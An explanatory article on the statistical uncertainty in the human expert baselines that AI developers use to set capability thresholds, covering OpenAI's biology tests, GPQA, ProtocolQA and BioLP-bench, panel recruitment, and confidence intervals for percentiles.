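# Uncertainty in human expert baselines that define AI capability thresholds

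## How expert performance comes to define a capability threshold

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, which name dangerous abilities and set out the extra protections that a model with those abilities would need. The main examples are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary under a framework. Typical thresholds concern help with biological weapons, attacks on well-defended computer systems, and the automation of AI research.

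Developers cannot directly observe most of these abilities in use. For example, they cannot give a new model to an aspiring bioterrorist to see whether it helps. They instead test the model on the relevant skills. A score of, say, 40 per cent means little by itself, so they often compare it with the scores of human experts on the same test.

An expert baseline is a figure that summarises how a panel of experts performed on a test. Panels usually have between a dozen and a few dozen people. If the developer had recruited other experts, or given the same ones more time, the baseline would probably have been different, and a model that scored close to it might have ended up on the other side of it. This matters because comparing the model with the baseline helps determine how heavily the model is protected before its public release.

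### From a written threshold to a decision

OpenAI's biology threshold is a useful example because the company publishes most of the numbers. Version 2 of its framework, dated April 2025, covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and sets a High and a Critical threshold for each. A model needs robust safeguards before release if it reaches High, and during development if it reaches Critical. The framework addresses harms on the scale of thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

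The High threshold for biology depends on what people could do with a model. A model reaches it by giving novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. Assistance is counterfactual if it goes beyond what novices could get from the tools available in 2021.

Nobody can grade a model directly against that sentence, so OpenAI uses a proxy. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a family of models released in July, the company hypothesizes that one of the main bottlenecks for a novice is learning to work in a wet lab, where people handle liquids, cells and viruses. On this view, the hard part is troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, the know-how that practitioners pick up at the bench and seldom write down. Most of the tests therefore ask about experiments that went wrong.

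Experts then take the test, unless its developers have already tested a panel. OpenAI reduces the panel's results to a single score, which it calls the indicative threshold for that test. Finally, the model takes the test, and a score above the indicative threshold counts as evidence that the model has reached the capability threshold.

The threshold concerns novices, but the performance level used to mark it comes from experts. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May to explain how the company's practices fit new Californian and European rules, helps connect the two. One of its risk tiers repeats the wording of the High biology threshold almost exactly, and its example of what a model at that tier does is to provide information "similar to direct interactions with subject matter experts". A novice with such a model can, in effect, consult an experienced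 virologist whenever a culture dies. If access to experts is what novices lack, then expert-level answers on a troubleshooting test are a sensible warning sign.

This inference is still a leap, because being told the right fix is different from carrying it out by hand. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, OpenAI concedes that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions about the bioweaponization pathways". Wet-lab uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with laboratory work, come closer to testing the threshold directly. OpenAI includes earlier studies of this kind in its evidence and acknowledges that further ones may change its conclusion.

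OpenAI sets certain levels of performance in advance as signs that a model "may have reached a capability threshold". It then weighs the results alongside other evidence, such as expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw harmful help out of the model) and third-party evaluations, to form what it calls a holistic judgment. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of company leaders, recommends safeguards, which OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects. For GPT-5.6, results on three of the four High biology tests exceeded the preset levels, and OpenAI decided to treat all three models in the family as High as a precaution.

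According to OpenAI, a low result on some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high result does not establish that it has. Setting the line too high is therefore much more dangerous than setting it too low. If the panel happened to be unusually strong, the line is too high, and the developer may be falsely reassured when a model falls short of it. A weak panel sets the line too low, so the developer gathers more evidence than it needed to or adds unnecessary safeguards, which is expensive and annoying for users.

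### Experts, novices and job titles in the frameworks

The whole comparison depends on whom the words "expert" and "novice" pick out, and the frameworks leave that mostly open.

OpenAI explains "novice" as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". A second-year biology student presumably qualifies, and perhaps so does a brewery technician with ten years at the bench, though the two would probably get very different help from the same model. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* adds that the threshold could be about enabling "0.01% or 100% of novices", and the text does not specify which. At the Critical level, the model helps "an expert", a term OpenAI does not explain.

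OpenAI uses job titles to define its thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if its effect equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. One sign of the Critical level is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". Readers who work in the industry will have a rough picture of a mid-career research engineer, but they might well disagree about how many years of experience that takes or what the engineer should be able to finish in a week.

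The *Frontier Governance Framework* sets similar tiers for loss of control, the risk that people can no longer direct, modify or shut down a model. The model falls short of "expert humans" at the bottom, is broadly equivalent to "an expert human" in the middle, and outperforms "the world's leading experts" at the top. OpenAI describes most of these tiers as exploratory, and it doesn't specify the experts' qualifications, length of experience or number for any tier.

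Some of this wording may soon change. In August, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after its Astra model neared the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The biology threshold was still in use in September, when OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) again asked whether the model gives meaningful assistance to "novice" actors.

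Anthropic comes closer to describing actual people. In version 3.4 of its policy, in force since July 2026, the first biological threshold concerns help for people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate STEM degree. The next threshold concerns novel weapons. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of a small number of "world-leading specialists" whom the team would otherwise have to recruit. One footnote gives "hundreds" as an example of that small number, and another describes the team as having millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top international programmes. One of the two ways a model can meet the AI research threshold is by being able to replace all of Anthropic's own research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five.

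These phrases narrow the reference population, which is the full set of people a panel represents. Someone could in principle list a few hundred specialists, and Anthropic's research staff can be identified from its payroll. But Anthropic does not attach a test or a cutoff to its thresholds. It says AI is moving too fast for it to give "highly specific advance detail" on the evaluations that will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. It asks for analysis and argument instead, and acknowledges that actors may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

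Anyone can check a score against a threshold fixed in advance, such as 31 per cent, and a developer who is eager to release a model cannot easily dispute it. But the number depends on who was tested. "Novice" and "subject matter expert" are too vague to determine whom to invite, so the recruiter has to define them, and that definition affects the threshold even though it never appears in the framework.

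### OpenAI's four tests for the High biology threshold

OpenAI uses four tests as evidence on whether a model has reached High capability in biology. The table gives each test's design and threshold as of the July 2026 system card.

| Test | Questions | Panel | Figure taken from the panel | Line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 350, select every true statement | 36 virology experts, mean score 22.1% | 78th percentile (30.8%), rounded, as an estimate of the 80th | 31% |
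| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108, short written answer | 19 PhD scientists with over a year of wet-lab experience | 80th percentile | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60, multiple choice with four options | Experts, number not stated | Consensus of the panel | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156, short written answer | 12 PhD experts | 80th percentile | 36.4% |

The virology questions come from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. PhD-level virologists wrote and reviewed them. Each question describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. A response earns credit only if it selects all the true statements and none of the false ones. Four statements allow 16 different selections and ten allow 1,024, so guessing rarely succeeds, and a person who judges nine out of ten statements correctly gets no credit. This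 strict scoring makes the virology experts' average of 22.1 per cent less surprising.

OpenAI took the experts' figures from a preprint by SecureBio, rather than running the panel itself, and derived the line from them. In the September card, OpenAI gives the size of the question set as 322, but the experts' figures and the 31 per cent line are unchanged. If the experts and the models answered somewhat different sets of questions, the comparison between them was not quite like for like.

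ProtocolQA Open-Ended started as a multiple-choice dataset from the research organisation FutureHouse. Each question presents a common published protocol (the written instructions for an experiment) with a serious error planted in it, describes the result in the lab, and asks how to fix the procedure. OpenAI changed 108 of the questions to require a short written answer, which it considers harder and more realistic than multiple choice.

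TroubleshootingBench applies the same idea to procedures that nobody can look up. Scientists with PhDs in virology, genetics, microbiology or protein engineering wrote down protocols they had used themselves. If a protocol came from a publication, they had to change several steps significantly. They wrote three questions for each of the 52 protocols, this time with subtler mistakes, such as a poor technique for homogenising a sample. After other experts reviewed the questions, a separate panel of 12 took the test.

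The 80th-percentile expert scored 54 per cent on ProtocolQA Open-Ended and 36.4 per cent on TroubleshootingBench. The questions differ in difficulty and the panels had different experts, so each score is meaningful as a threshold only on its own test, and the higher score is not necessarily the stricter standard.

The tacit-knowledge test uses a consensus baseline instead. OpenAI built the test with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific and has never published the questions, which span five stages in the creation of a biological threat. Some require a person to track down whoever wrote the relevant papers or to know people in the field, and others can be answered only by someone who has tried the protocol. To set the baseline, the developer fills in a single answer sheet with the panel's most common answer to each question and marks it. A score of 80 per cent on 60 questions means that the most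 common answer was right on 48 of them, and possibly no individual expert scored that high. This score is unrelated to the 80th percentile in the other rows. OpenAI does not state in either card how many experts voted.

All four lines were still in place in September 2026. By then OpenAI was considering retiring the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench because of saturation, which is when a test no longer separates stronger models from weaker ones. The company has other tests for the Critical biology threshold, and several of their lines draw on surveys of what score experts would find worrying.

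### Percentiles, sampling error and confidence intervals

Three of the four lines are based on a percentile. The 80th percentile of a group is the lowest score that at least 80 per cent of its members score at or below. In a panel of 12, 80 per cent is 9.6 people, so the 80th percentile is the tenth score from the bottom, or third from the top. In a panel of 19 it is the sixteenth from the bottom, and in a panel of 36 the twenty-ninth. Statistical software often blends two neighbouring scores, so a published percentile may lie between two experts' scores. Either way, the line depends directly on the scores of one or two people, and everyone else affects it only by ranking above or below them.

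The same counting probably explains the figure of 78 in the virology row. Twenty-eight is 77.8 per cent of 36, so 30.8 per cent looks like the score of the twenty-eighth expert. The 80th percentile would then be the score of the next expert up, which the system card does not include and which cannot be lower than 30.8 per cent. In July OpenAI called its 31 per cent a "conservative estimate", which is fair in terms of safety, because if the next expert scored above 31 per cent, the threshold is slightly too low and a model would cross it slightly too early.

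If OpenAI recruited another 12 equally qualified PhD experts for TroubleshootingBench, their 80th percentile score would almost certainly differ from the first panel's 36.4 per cent. It might be 33 or 41 per cent. This variation, which comes from testing one set of experts rather than another, is called sampling error, and it occurs even when nobody makes a mistake. It shrinks slowly as the panel grows. The typical error of an average falls with the square root of the number of people, so halving it requires a panel four times as large.

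A confidence interval expresses sampling error as a range around the estimate, usually at the 95 per cent level. If a researcher drew many panels at random from the same population and calculated an interval from each by the same method, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the population's true value, such as the real 80th percentile among all scientists of that kind. The percentage describes how reliable the method is over many repetitions. The researcher cannot tell whether any one interval contains the true value.

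OpenAI states each of its four lines as a single number with no interval. In the September card, it does report 95 per cent confidence intervals for how often its models withstand a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a model past its safety training. Calculating similar intervals for the expert lines would require the experts' individual scores, and with only 12 or 19 experts the intervals could be wide.

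An interval of this kind reflects only chance variation in which experts were sampled. If the panel consisted of the wrong sort of scientist, or if the experts gave up early because the pay was poor, a larger panel recruited and paid the same way would narrow the interval without correcting the estimate.

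## Who counts as an expert

The word "expert" covers at least four kinds of qualification that a recruiter might look for in a panel member. One is a credential, usually a PhD. Another is training in the field the questions cover, as when virologists answer questions about virology. A third is hands-on experience, such as years spent growing cells. A fourth is top standing among peers, like that of the "world-leading specialists" in Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons.

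Different definitions of "expert" give different reference populations. Holders of a biology PhD include patent lawyers who have not done lab work since graduate school. Working virologists are a far smaller group, and some of them work only on computers. A technician with fifteen years of hands-on cell culture experience may not have a doctorate. A developer could honestly describe a panel from any of these groups as experts, but the panels would probably score differently.

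McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, that the word "expert" could cover people whose expertise has little bearing on the threat in question. They want developers to state how many people took the test, their fields, and their education or professional experience.

### Credentials, experience and standing

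Researchers apply the PhD qualification loosely, even though it should be the easiest to check. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which presents a set of difficult science problems from OpenAI, credits the research questions to "PhD scientists", a term it uses to include doctoral candidates. OpenAI's announcement of the same problems, *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025), states that all of these experts hold a relevant PhD, then lists doctoral candidates among them.

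The term "expert" can be used quite loosely. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) compares models with 171 people, including 43 faculty or academic staff, 43 postdoctoral researchers, 51 doctoral students and 18 predoctoral students. Two in five of the "human experts" in the title were therefore students. The participants may have been good judges of neuroscience, since they averaged 10.1 years of experience in the field, but a reader who took "expert" to mean someone with a doctorate would misunderstand who was tested.

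Hands-on experience matters most on tests of troubleshooting, and a biology PhD doesn't guarantee it because the research can be entirely computational. OpenAI asked for more than a year of wet-lab work when it recruited for its open-ended version of ProtocolQA, which excludes theorists but admits recent graduates. More senior researchers may also do less hands-on work. A professor who spends the week writing grant applications could well do worse on a question about a failed cell culture than the doctoral student who works with that culture every day.

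On MMMU, a test that combines images and text across many academic subjects, the date at which models match human experts shifts by at least 17 months depending on the standing of the experts used for comparison. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 scored 78.2 per cent and called it the first model to be "competitive with human experts" on the test. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) instead compares models with the best human expert, who scored 88.6 per cent. The leading model in February 2026 was still just short of that, at 88.2 per cent.

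Top experts are also hard to recruit because there are so few of them. For the olympiad part of FrontierScience, OpenAI worked with 42 former medallists and national team coaches, whose medals provide a public record of how they ranked. No similar record exists for skill at growing viruses. Comparing a model with a panel of ordinary postdocs can show that it outperforms ordinary postdocs, but not whether it could replace one of the few hundred specialists Anthropic's threshold refers to.

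### A PhD scientist outside their own specialty

A physicist with a PhD who answers a graduate-level question about organic chemistry is working outside their field. GPQA, a multiple-choice science test that David Rein and colleagues released in November 2023, shows how much that mismatch can matter.

GPQA has 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, intended to be "Google-proof", so that a search engine would be of little help. According to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who held or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field got 65 per cent right. Highly skilled people from outside the field got 34 per cent, even with free use of the web and an average of more than half an hour per question. CodeSOTA's *Reasoning benchmarks* describes the outsiders as experts who were not specialists in the subject.

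Blind guessing yields 25 per cent, so the outsiders did only slightly better than chance. If a person knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses at random on the rest, the expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. Under this model, the specialists knew about 53 per cent of the answers and the outsiders about 12 per cent. These figures are rough because real test-takers can often eliminate an option or two, but general scientific training seems to have helped very little here without expertise in the right field.

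Careless recruitment could lower the baseline substantially by mixing specialists with outsiders. If half the panel were outsiders, its average would be about 50 per cent. A model that scored 55 per cent would then beat the panel but still score ten points below the specialists.

On a test like GPQA, a physicist should not count as an expert in chemistry. In OpenAI's biology framework, a physicist might fit better among the novices. People from neighboring fields are harder to classify. A bacteriologist who answers a question about growing a virus, for example, already knows sterile technique and many other laboratory methods that virologists use. GPQA's figures cover people inside and outside a broad field, but they do not show how quickly performance falls off in between.

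Researchers can avoid the problem by giving each person only questions from their own area. *SciPredict* (2026), which tests predictions of experimental outcomes, describes matching each expert's field to the subfields of the tasks. This measures specialist knowledge more fairly, but the baseline then represents a team of specialists. The model still answers every question, and perhaps no individual on the panel could reach the team's score on the whole test.

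McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to disclose when they graded each person only on questions that matched that person's expertise. Whether a team is the right comparison depends on the threshold. OpenAI's comparison with consulting subject matter experts suggests access to several people, while Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns a model that can stand in for one specialist.

### The GPQA expert baseline

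Companies and journalists often cite GPQA when they describe a model as "PhD-level". At least four different figures have served as the human score.

| Expert score | Who took the test | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | Original panel, holding or pursuing PhDs | Full benchmark |
| 74% | Same panel, discounting mistakes the experts recognised in retrospect | Full benchmark |
| 81.2% | Original expert validators | Diamond subset |
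| Just under 70% | PhD holders recruited by OpenAI in 2024 | Diamond subset |

The Diamond subset consists of 198 especially hard questions, and most developers now report scores on it. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, GPQA's creators kept a question if both expert validators answered it correctly and most of the non-experts got it wrong. That can't be the exact rule, because the validators would then have scored 100 per cent on the subset. The creators may also have accepted questions where an expert answered wrongly and later recognised the mistake. A similar allowance raises expert accuracy from 65 per cent to 74.

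Even under a looser rule, the validators helped to choose the questions on which they were then scored. Removing most of the questions they had failed would raise their score, so 81.2 per cent probably overstates how well a new group of similar experts would do.

OpenAI recruited such a group in 2024, asking experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions. They scored just under 70 per cent, according to a *Nature* report excerpted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. Credentials do not explain why they did worse than the original validators, because OpenAI's requirement was stricter. The selection of questions probably explains part of the difference. The rest could come from the people, their fields or their effort, but OpenAI did not state the panel's size or how it assigned questions in its announcement.

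The choice between these two baselines changes which model counts as the first to surpass human experts. OpenAI announced that its o1 model was the first to do so on the test, with a score of 77.3 per cent on a single attempt. Stanford HAI uses the 81.2 per cent baseline and considers o3 the first, with a score of 87.7 per cent in late 2024.

The overall score also hides large differences between subjects, with o1 scoring 92.8 per cent in physics, 69.2 in biology and 64.7 in chemistry. OpenAI did not publish the panel's scores by subject in the announcement, so readers cannot tell whether o1 outperformed the biologists at biology, the comparison that would matter for a biological threshold. The company cautioned that the result did not show that o1 was more capable than a PhD "in all respects".

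Later citations made it less clear where GPQA's expert baselines came from. In 2025, OpenAI gave the expert baseline as 70 per cent, and Wang and colleagues attribute that number to the original 2023 paper. It matches none of the original panel's figures in the table and probably comes from OpenAI's own panel, whose result was very close to it. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* gives the 65 per cent figure alongside the Diamond subset, although the experts scored 65 per cent on the full benchmark.

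The choice of experts does not affect the verdict for current models. Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3 per cent, about 15 points above the highest of the four baselines. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) called GPQA "clearly saturated" in May, and Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models (*GPQA Diamond*). The choice mattered for a few months in 2024, when the best models scored between 70 and 81 per cent.

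### Two tests of laboratory protocols

Expert scores are even harder to interpret when both the questions and the panel change, as happened with two tests of whether a person or model can find what is wrong with a laboratory protocol.

The original ProtocolQA, from FutureHouse, is multiple choice. Human experts who could search the internet scored about 79 per cent on it, and OpenAI's o1-preview model scored 81. BioLP-bench, which Ivanov published in 2024, covers 11 techniques, including viral infection and DNA sequencing. According to *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), the task is to identify the mistake that would make an experiment fail while ignoring harmless changes to the text. Answers are open-ended, and a language model grades them. Experts scored 38 per cent and o1-preview scored 36.

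ProtocolQA used PhD-level scientists as its experts, while Ivanov used graduate students for BioLP-bench because money was short, and has expressed doubt that the two panels are comparable. So although the model and the experts both scored about half as high on BioLP-bench, the drop doesn't establish that it is twice as hard.

| | ProtocolQA, multiple choice | BioLP-bench, open-ended |
|---|---|---|
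| PhD-level scientists | 79% | No result |
| Graduate students | No result | 38% |
| o1-preview | 81% | 36% |

Because of the empty cells, we can't tell how much of the 41-point gap between the expert scores comes from harder questions and how much from differences between the panels. If the PhD-level scientists would have scored 60 per cent on BioLP-bench, harder questions account for 19 points and the weaker panel for the other 22. The model, at 36 per cent, is then far below the scientists. If they would have scored 40 per cent, nearly the whole gap comes from the questions, and the model is almost level with them. The published results fit both possibilities equally well. The students may even have been the stronger panel, if they spent more time doing lab work.

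The questions differ in several ways, including format. Multiple choice lets people guess or work backwards from the options. When OpenAI rewrote some ProtocolQA questions to require a written answer, the expert baseline was only 54 per cent. This suggests that format matters a great deal, although the expert panel had changed there too.

Model scores can't reliably measure the difference in difficulty between the two tests, because the result depends heavily on the model. The score of o1-preview on BioLP-bench was 44 per cent of its score on ProtocolQA. Applying the same ratio to the PhD-level scientists predicts that they would have scored about 35 per cent on BioLP-bench, close to what the graduate students got. GPT-4o scored 53 per cent on ProtocolQA and 17 on BioLP-bench, and an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 48 and 7.1. Their ratios predict expert scores of about 25 and 12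 per cent. The two tests evidently draw on somewhat different abilities, and models are uneven in those abilities.

The direct solution would be to give BioLP-bench to PhD-level scientists, or ProtocolQA to graduate students, under the same conditions as the original panels. Until somebody does so, a model that matches the BioLP-bench baseline is known only to match graduate students, even if the baseline is labeled "expert".

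### How recruitment shapes the panel

Even if a developer defines the reference population carefully, the sample can have selection bias, a systematic difference between the people who take part and the people they are supposed to represent.

Recruiting experts from a single laboratory is convenient but can bias the baseline. Colleagues share protocols, suppliers and habits, so they may all miss a question about an unfamiliar technique. Twelve virologists from one laboratory therefore give less information about virologists in general than twelve from different institutions. McCaslin and colleagues use single-laboratory recruitment as their example of a bias that developers must disclose.

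Most panels also depend on who has spare hours for paid piecework. Doctoral students and freelancers are more likely to accept than the head of a busy high-containment laboratory. This probably excludes the most eminent scientists but may favour people who still work at the bench, so it could raise or lower the score. Recruitment can also be geographically uneven. The published percentages for the *SciPredict* panel fit a group of 39, with 13 people from the United States, seven from Argentina and six from the United Kingdom. That mix probably reflects the recruiters' contacts, or where the pay was attractive, more than where the world's scientists live.

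Open invitations have a similar weakness. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* recruited 202 people through social media and an email newsletter, so its sample came from neuroscientists who follow such channels and were curious enough to respond. It then excluded 31 participants, some for failing attention checks and others for not using the rating scales or admitting to cheating. These exclusions are sensible, but they mean the baseline describes attentive, honest volunteers, who may differ from neuroscientists at large.

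Question writers are convenient to recruit because the developer already has them under contract. But they know what sort of error the test contains and how writers tend to hide it, and they may have reviewed some of the questions. In FrontierScience, for example, the experts check one another's problems, which is good quality control but would make them unsuitable for the baseline. *SciPredict* recruited a separate group for its baseline, as OpenAI did for TroubleshootingBench. If writers take the test, their advantage is likely to raise the baseline, and a model could then look safely below expert level when it isn't.

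McCaslin and colleagues set out what to report about recruitment, but they do not estimate by how many points any of these biases shifts a baseline score. To measure that, a developer would have to give the same questions to panels recruited in different ways, with the same time, tools and pay.

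## What a small panel of experts can establish

Even if a developer had no recruitment problems and picked its 12 experts at random from a complete list, the baseline would still have sampling error. Statisticians can calculate the likely size of that error, at least under simple assumptions.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents a software library for analysing AI evaluations, found virtually no guidance on which confidence intervals to use with fewer than 100 data points. McCaslin and colleagues warn that small samples make baselines noisy, and under their standard a developer earns full credit only if it reports a measure of uncertainty with the human scores. In their example report, an imaginary panel of 15 experts averages 62 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 51.7 to 72.3, a range of just over 20 points.

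### The standard error of an average

The average is the easiest baseline to analyse. Let σ be the standard deviation of scores in the reference population, which is roughly the typical distance between one expert's score and the population average. Its square, σ², is the variance. When independent quantities are added, their variances add too, so the total of *n* randomly chosen experts' scores has a variance of *n*σ². The panel's average is this total divided by *n*, so its variance is *n*σ² divided by *n*², or σ²/*n*. The square root, σ/√*n*, is the standard error, which is roughly the typical distance between the panel's average and the population average.

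Nobody knows σ, so researchers substitute the standard deviation of the panel's scores. OpenAI does not report this figure for the 36 virologists, but two figures it does report allow a rough estimate. If the scores follow a bell curve, the 78th percentile lies about 0.77 standard deviations above the average. The virologists' 78th percentile was 30.8 per cent and their average was 22.1 per cent, a difference of 8.7 points, so the standard deviation is about 8.7/0.77, or 11 points. The standard error of their average is then 11/√36, or 1.8 points. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, from roughly 18 to 26 per cent.

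SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) puts the expert baseline on its virology test at 21.6 per cent instead of 22.1. The figures may differ because the report compares models with the median expert, or because the set of questions changed. The half-point difference is about a quarter of a standard error, so it hardly matters.

For 12 experts with the same spread of scores, the standard error would be 3.2 points. A panel that small also gives a poor estimate of the standard deviation, so the usual multiplier rises from 2 to 2.2, and the interval would extend about seven points each way.

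However, three of OpenAI's four biology lines are percentiles, and a high percentile is harder to estimate than an average. In a large sample, the standard error of a percentile is √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n*) divided by the height of the population's distribution curve at that percentile, where *q* is 0.8 for the 80th percentile. On a bell curve, the height there is 0.28/σ, so the standard error is 1.43σ/√*n*. That is 43 per cent larger than the standard error of the average, so a developer would need about twice as many experts to estimate the 80th percentile as precisely as the average. The standard error of the 80th percentile would be 2.6 points for the virologists and about 4.5 points for a panel of 12 with the same spread.

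This formula requires the shape of the curve, and a dozen scores are too few to determine it. For instance, the experts might form two clusters, because those who have used the techniques in the test score well above those who have only read about them. The height of the curve at the 80th percentile could then take almost any value.

### An interval from ranked scores

Another method makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. The University of Virginia Library illustrates it with the heights of spider webs. A randomly chosen web has an even chance of being below the true median height, so the number of webs in a sample that are below it behaves like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. One can then calculate the chance that the true median lies between, say, the heights of the 15th and 25th webs in order of height.

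For the 80th percentile the coin is biased. Let *T* be the true 80th percentile of the reference population. Each randomly chosen expert has a 0.8 chance of scoring below *T*, whatever the shape of the curve. The number of panellists below *T*, called *K*, then follows a binomial distribution, as the textbook extract *Confidence interval for a median and other quantiles* explains. The chance that exactly *k* of *n* experts score below *T* is

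C(*n*, *k*) × 0.8*ᵏ* × 0.2*ⁿ*⁻*ᵏ*

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*.

If the experts' scores are ranked from lowest to highest and exactly nine are below *T*, then *T* lies between the ninth and tenth scores. More generally, *T* lies between the *r*th and *s*th scores whenever *K*, the number of experts who score below *T*, is at least *r* and at most *s* − 1. The chance that this interval contains *T* is the sum of the binomial probabilities for those values of *K*.

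With 12 experts, as on TroubleshootingBench, the widest possible interval between two of the panel's scores runs from the lowest to the highest. It misses *T* if all 12 experts score below *T*, which has a probability of 0.8¹², or 6.9 per cent, or if all 12 score above *T*, which has a probability of about four in a billion. The interval therefore contains the true 80th percentile 93.1 per cent of the time, so a panel of 12 is too small to give a 95 per cent interval by this method.

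A thirteenth expert lowers the chance of a miss to 5.5 per cent and a fourteenth lowers it to 4.4 per cent, so 14 is the smallest panel that allows a 95 per cent interval for the 80th percentile. Almost all the remaining risk is that *T* lies above the highest score. The developer can therefore start the interval at the seventh-lowest score instead of the lowest, and it will still contain *T* 95.4 per cent of the time.

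The minimum panel size rises steeply for higher percentiles, because the chance that a whole panel falls below the true value is *qⁿ*. Six experts are enough for the median, but the 90th percentile needs at least 29, the 95th needs 59 and the 99th needs 299. A developer could not use a random panel of ordinary size to find out how the top 1 per cent of biologists would score, and would have to identify those people in advance.

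Small panels are much better at showing how low the 80th percentile, *T*, might be than how high it might be. In a panel of 12, there is a 98 per cent chance that *T* is above the seventh-lowest score. The panel cannot provide a reliable upper limit, because *T* may exceed every score in it.

With 19 experts, as on ProtocolQA Open-Ended, the interval from the 12th-lowest score to the highest contains *T* 96.2 per cent of the time. Its upper end is still the best score on the panel, so one exceptional scientist could widen it by many points. With 36 experts, the interval from the 24th-lowest score to the 34th-lowest contains *T* 96.6 per cent of the time, and the two highest scores no longer affect it.

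The textbook extract calls its version a large-sample method, but 12 is a small sample. A common shortcut replaces the binomial distribution with a bell curve. For 12 experts, the expected number below *T* is 9.6, with a standard deviation of 1.39, so the shortcut puts the ends of the interval at ranks 6.9 and 12.3, the second of which is above the highest possible rank of 12. Adding the exact binomial probabilities avoids this problem and is quick to do in a spreadsheet.

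The same reasoning gives a range for where the expert who sets the threshold stands in the reference population. If a developer drew many random panels of 12, the tenth-ranked member would fall between the 52nd and 95th percentiles of the population in 95 per cent of them.

| Panel size | Rank that marks the 80th percentile | Ranked scores that bracket the true value | Chance that they do | Where that expert may really stand |
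|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10th | 1st to 12th | 93.1% | 52nd to 95th percentile |
| 19 | 16th | 12th to 19th | 96.2% | 60th to 94th percentile |
| 36 | 29th | 24th to 34th | 96.6% | 64th to 90th percentile |

The "80th-percentile expert" in a panel of 12 could be close to average for the profession or close to the top of it, and the panel's scores are barely enough to distinguish the two. A 95 per cent interval for the population median runs from the third-lowest score to the tenth-lowest, which is also the score that marks the panel's 80th percentile.

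Without the experts' individual scores, one can convert ranks into percentage points only roughly, by assuming a bell curve with a standard deviation of 11 points. The virologists' interval would then run from about 26 to 38 per cent, around a line of 31. If the TroubleshootingBench panel had the same spread, its seventh-ranked and highest scores would be around 28 and 45 per cent, on either side of OpenAI's line of 36.4. These figures are guesses that give an idea of the scale of the uncertainty, and the panel cannot support anything close to the precision of a tenth of a percentage point.

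### Why short tests push the upper percentiles up

An expert's score is an inexact measure of their ability, because a test contains only some of the questions the developer could have asked. The discussion so far has treated each score as exact.

Wu (2005), in *The Role of Plausible Values in Large-Scale Surveys*, separates the two kinds of error with an example. A researcher can estimate the share of a town's residents who are over 60 by asking a random sample their ages, and the only error comes from who is sampled. To estimate the share who cannot speak English, the researcher must also test each person on a small part of the language, so each person's result is uncertain. Wu calls this uncertainty measurement error.

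Measurement error has little effect on a panel's average, because good and bad luck tend to cancel out, but it inflates high percentiles. Experts who score near the top of a panel were probably lucky with their questions, and those near the bottom were probably unlucky, so the observed scores are more spread out than the experts' underlying abilities.

In an extreme hypothetical case, every virologist on a panel has the same 22.1 per cent chance of answering any question correctly. The true 80th percentile, like every other percentile, is then 22.1 per cent. If each virologist answers 20 questions, the expected number of correct answers is 4.4, but about 27 per cent of them will get six or more by luck alone. The 80th percentile of the observed scores is therefore six out of 20, or 30 per cent.

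A threshold set there would be nearly eight points above the ability of every expert in the population. Recruiting more experts would not help, because a panel of 3,600 would also have an 80th percentile of about 30 per cent. Longer tests would help, since the observed 80th percentile falls to about 26 per cent with 100 questions per expert and to 24 per cent with 350, the number in OpenAI's July version of the virology test.

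The actual virology line of 31 per cent is not necessarily an artefact, even though it is close to the hypothetical result of 30. Real virologists differ in ability, and some of the spread in their scores must reflect this. How much depends on the number of questions each one answered. If each of the 36 had answered only 20, chance would contribute a standard deviation of about 9.3 points to their scores. Variances add, so subtracting 9.3² from the observed 11² leaves a true spread of about 5.9 points. On a bell curve, the true 80th percentile would then be about 27 per cent, four points below the line. With 100 questions each, the same correction would lower the 80th percentile by less than a point.

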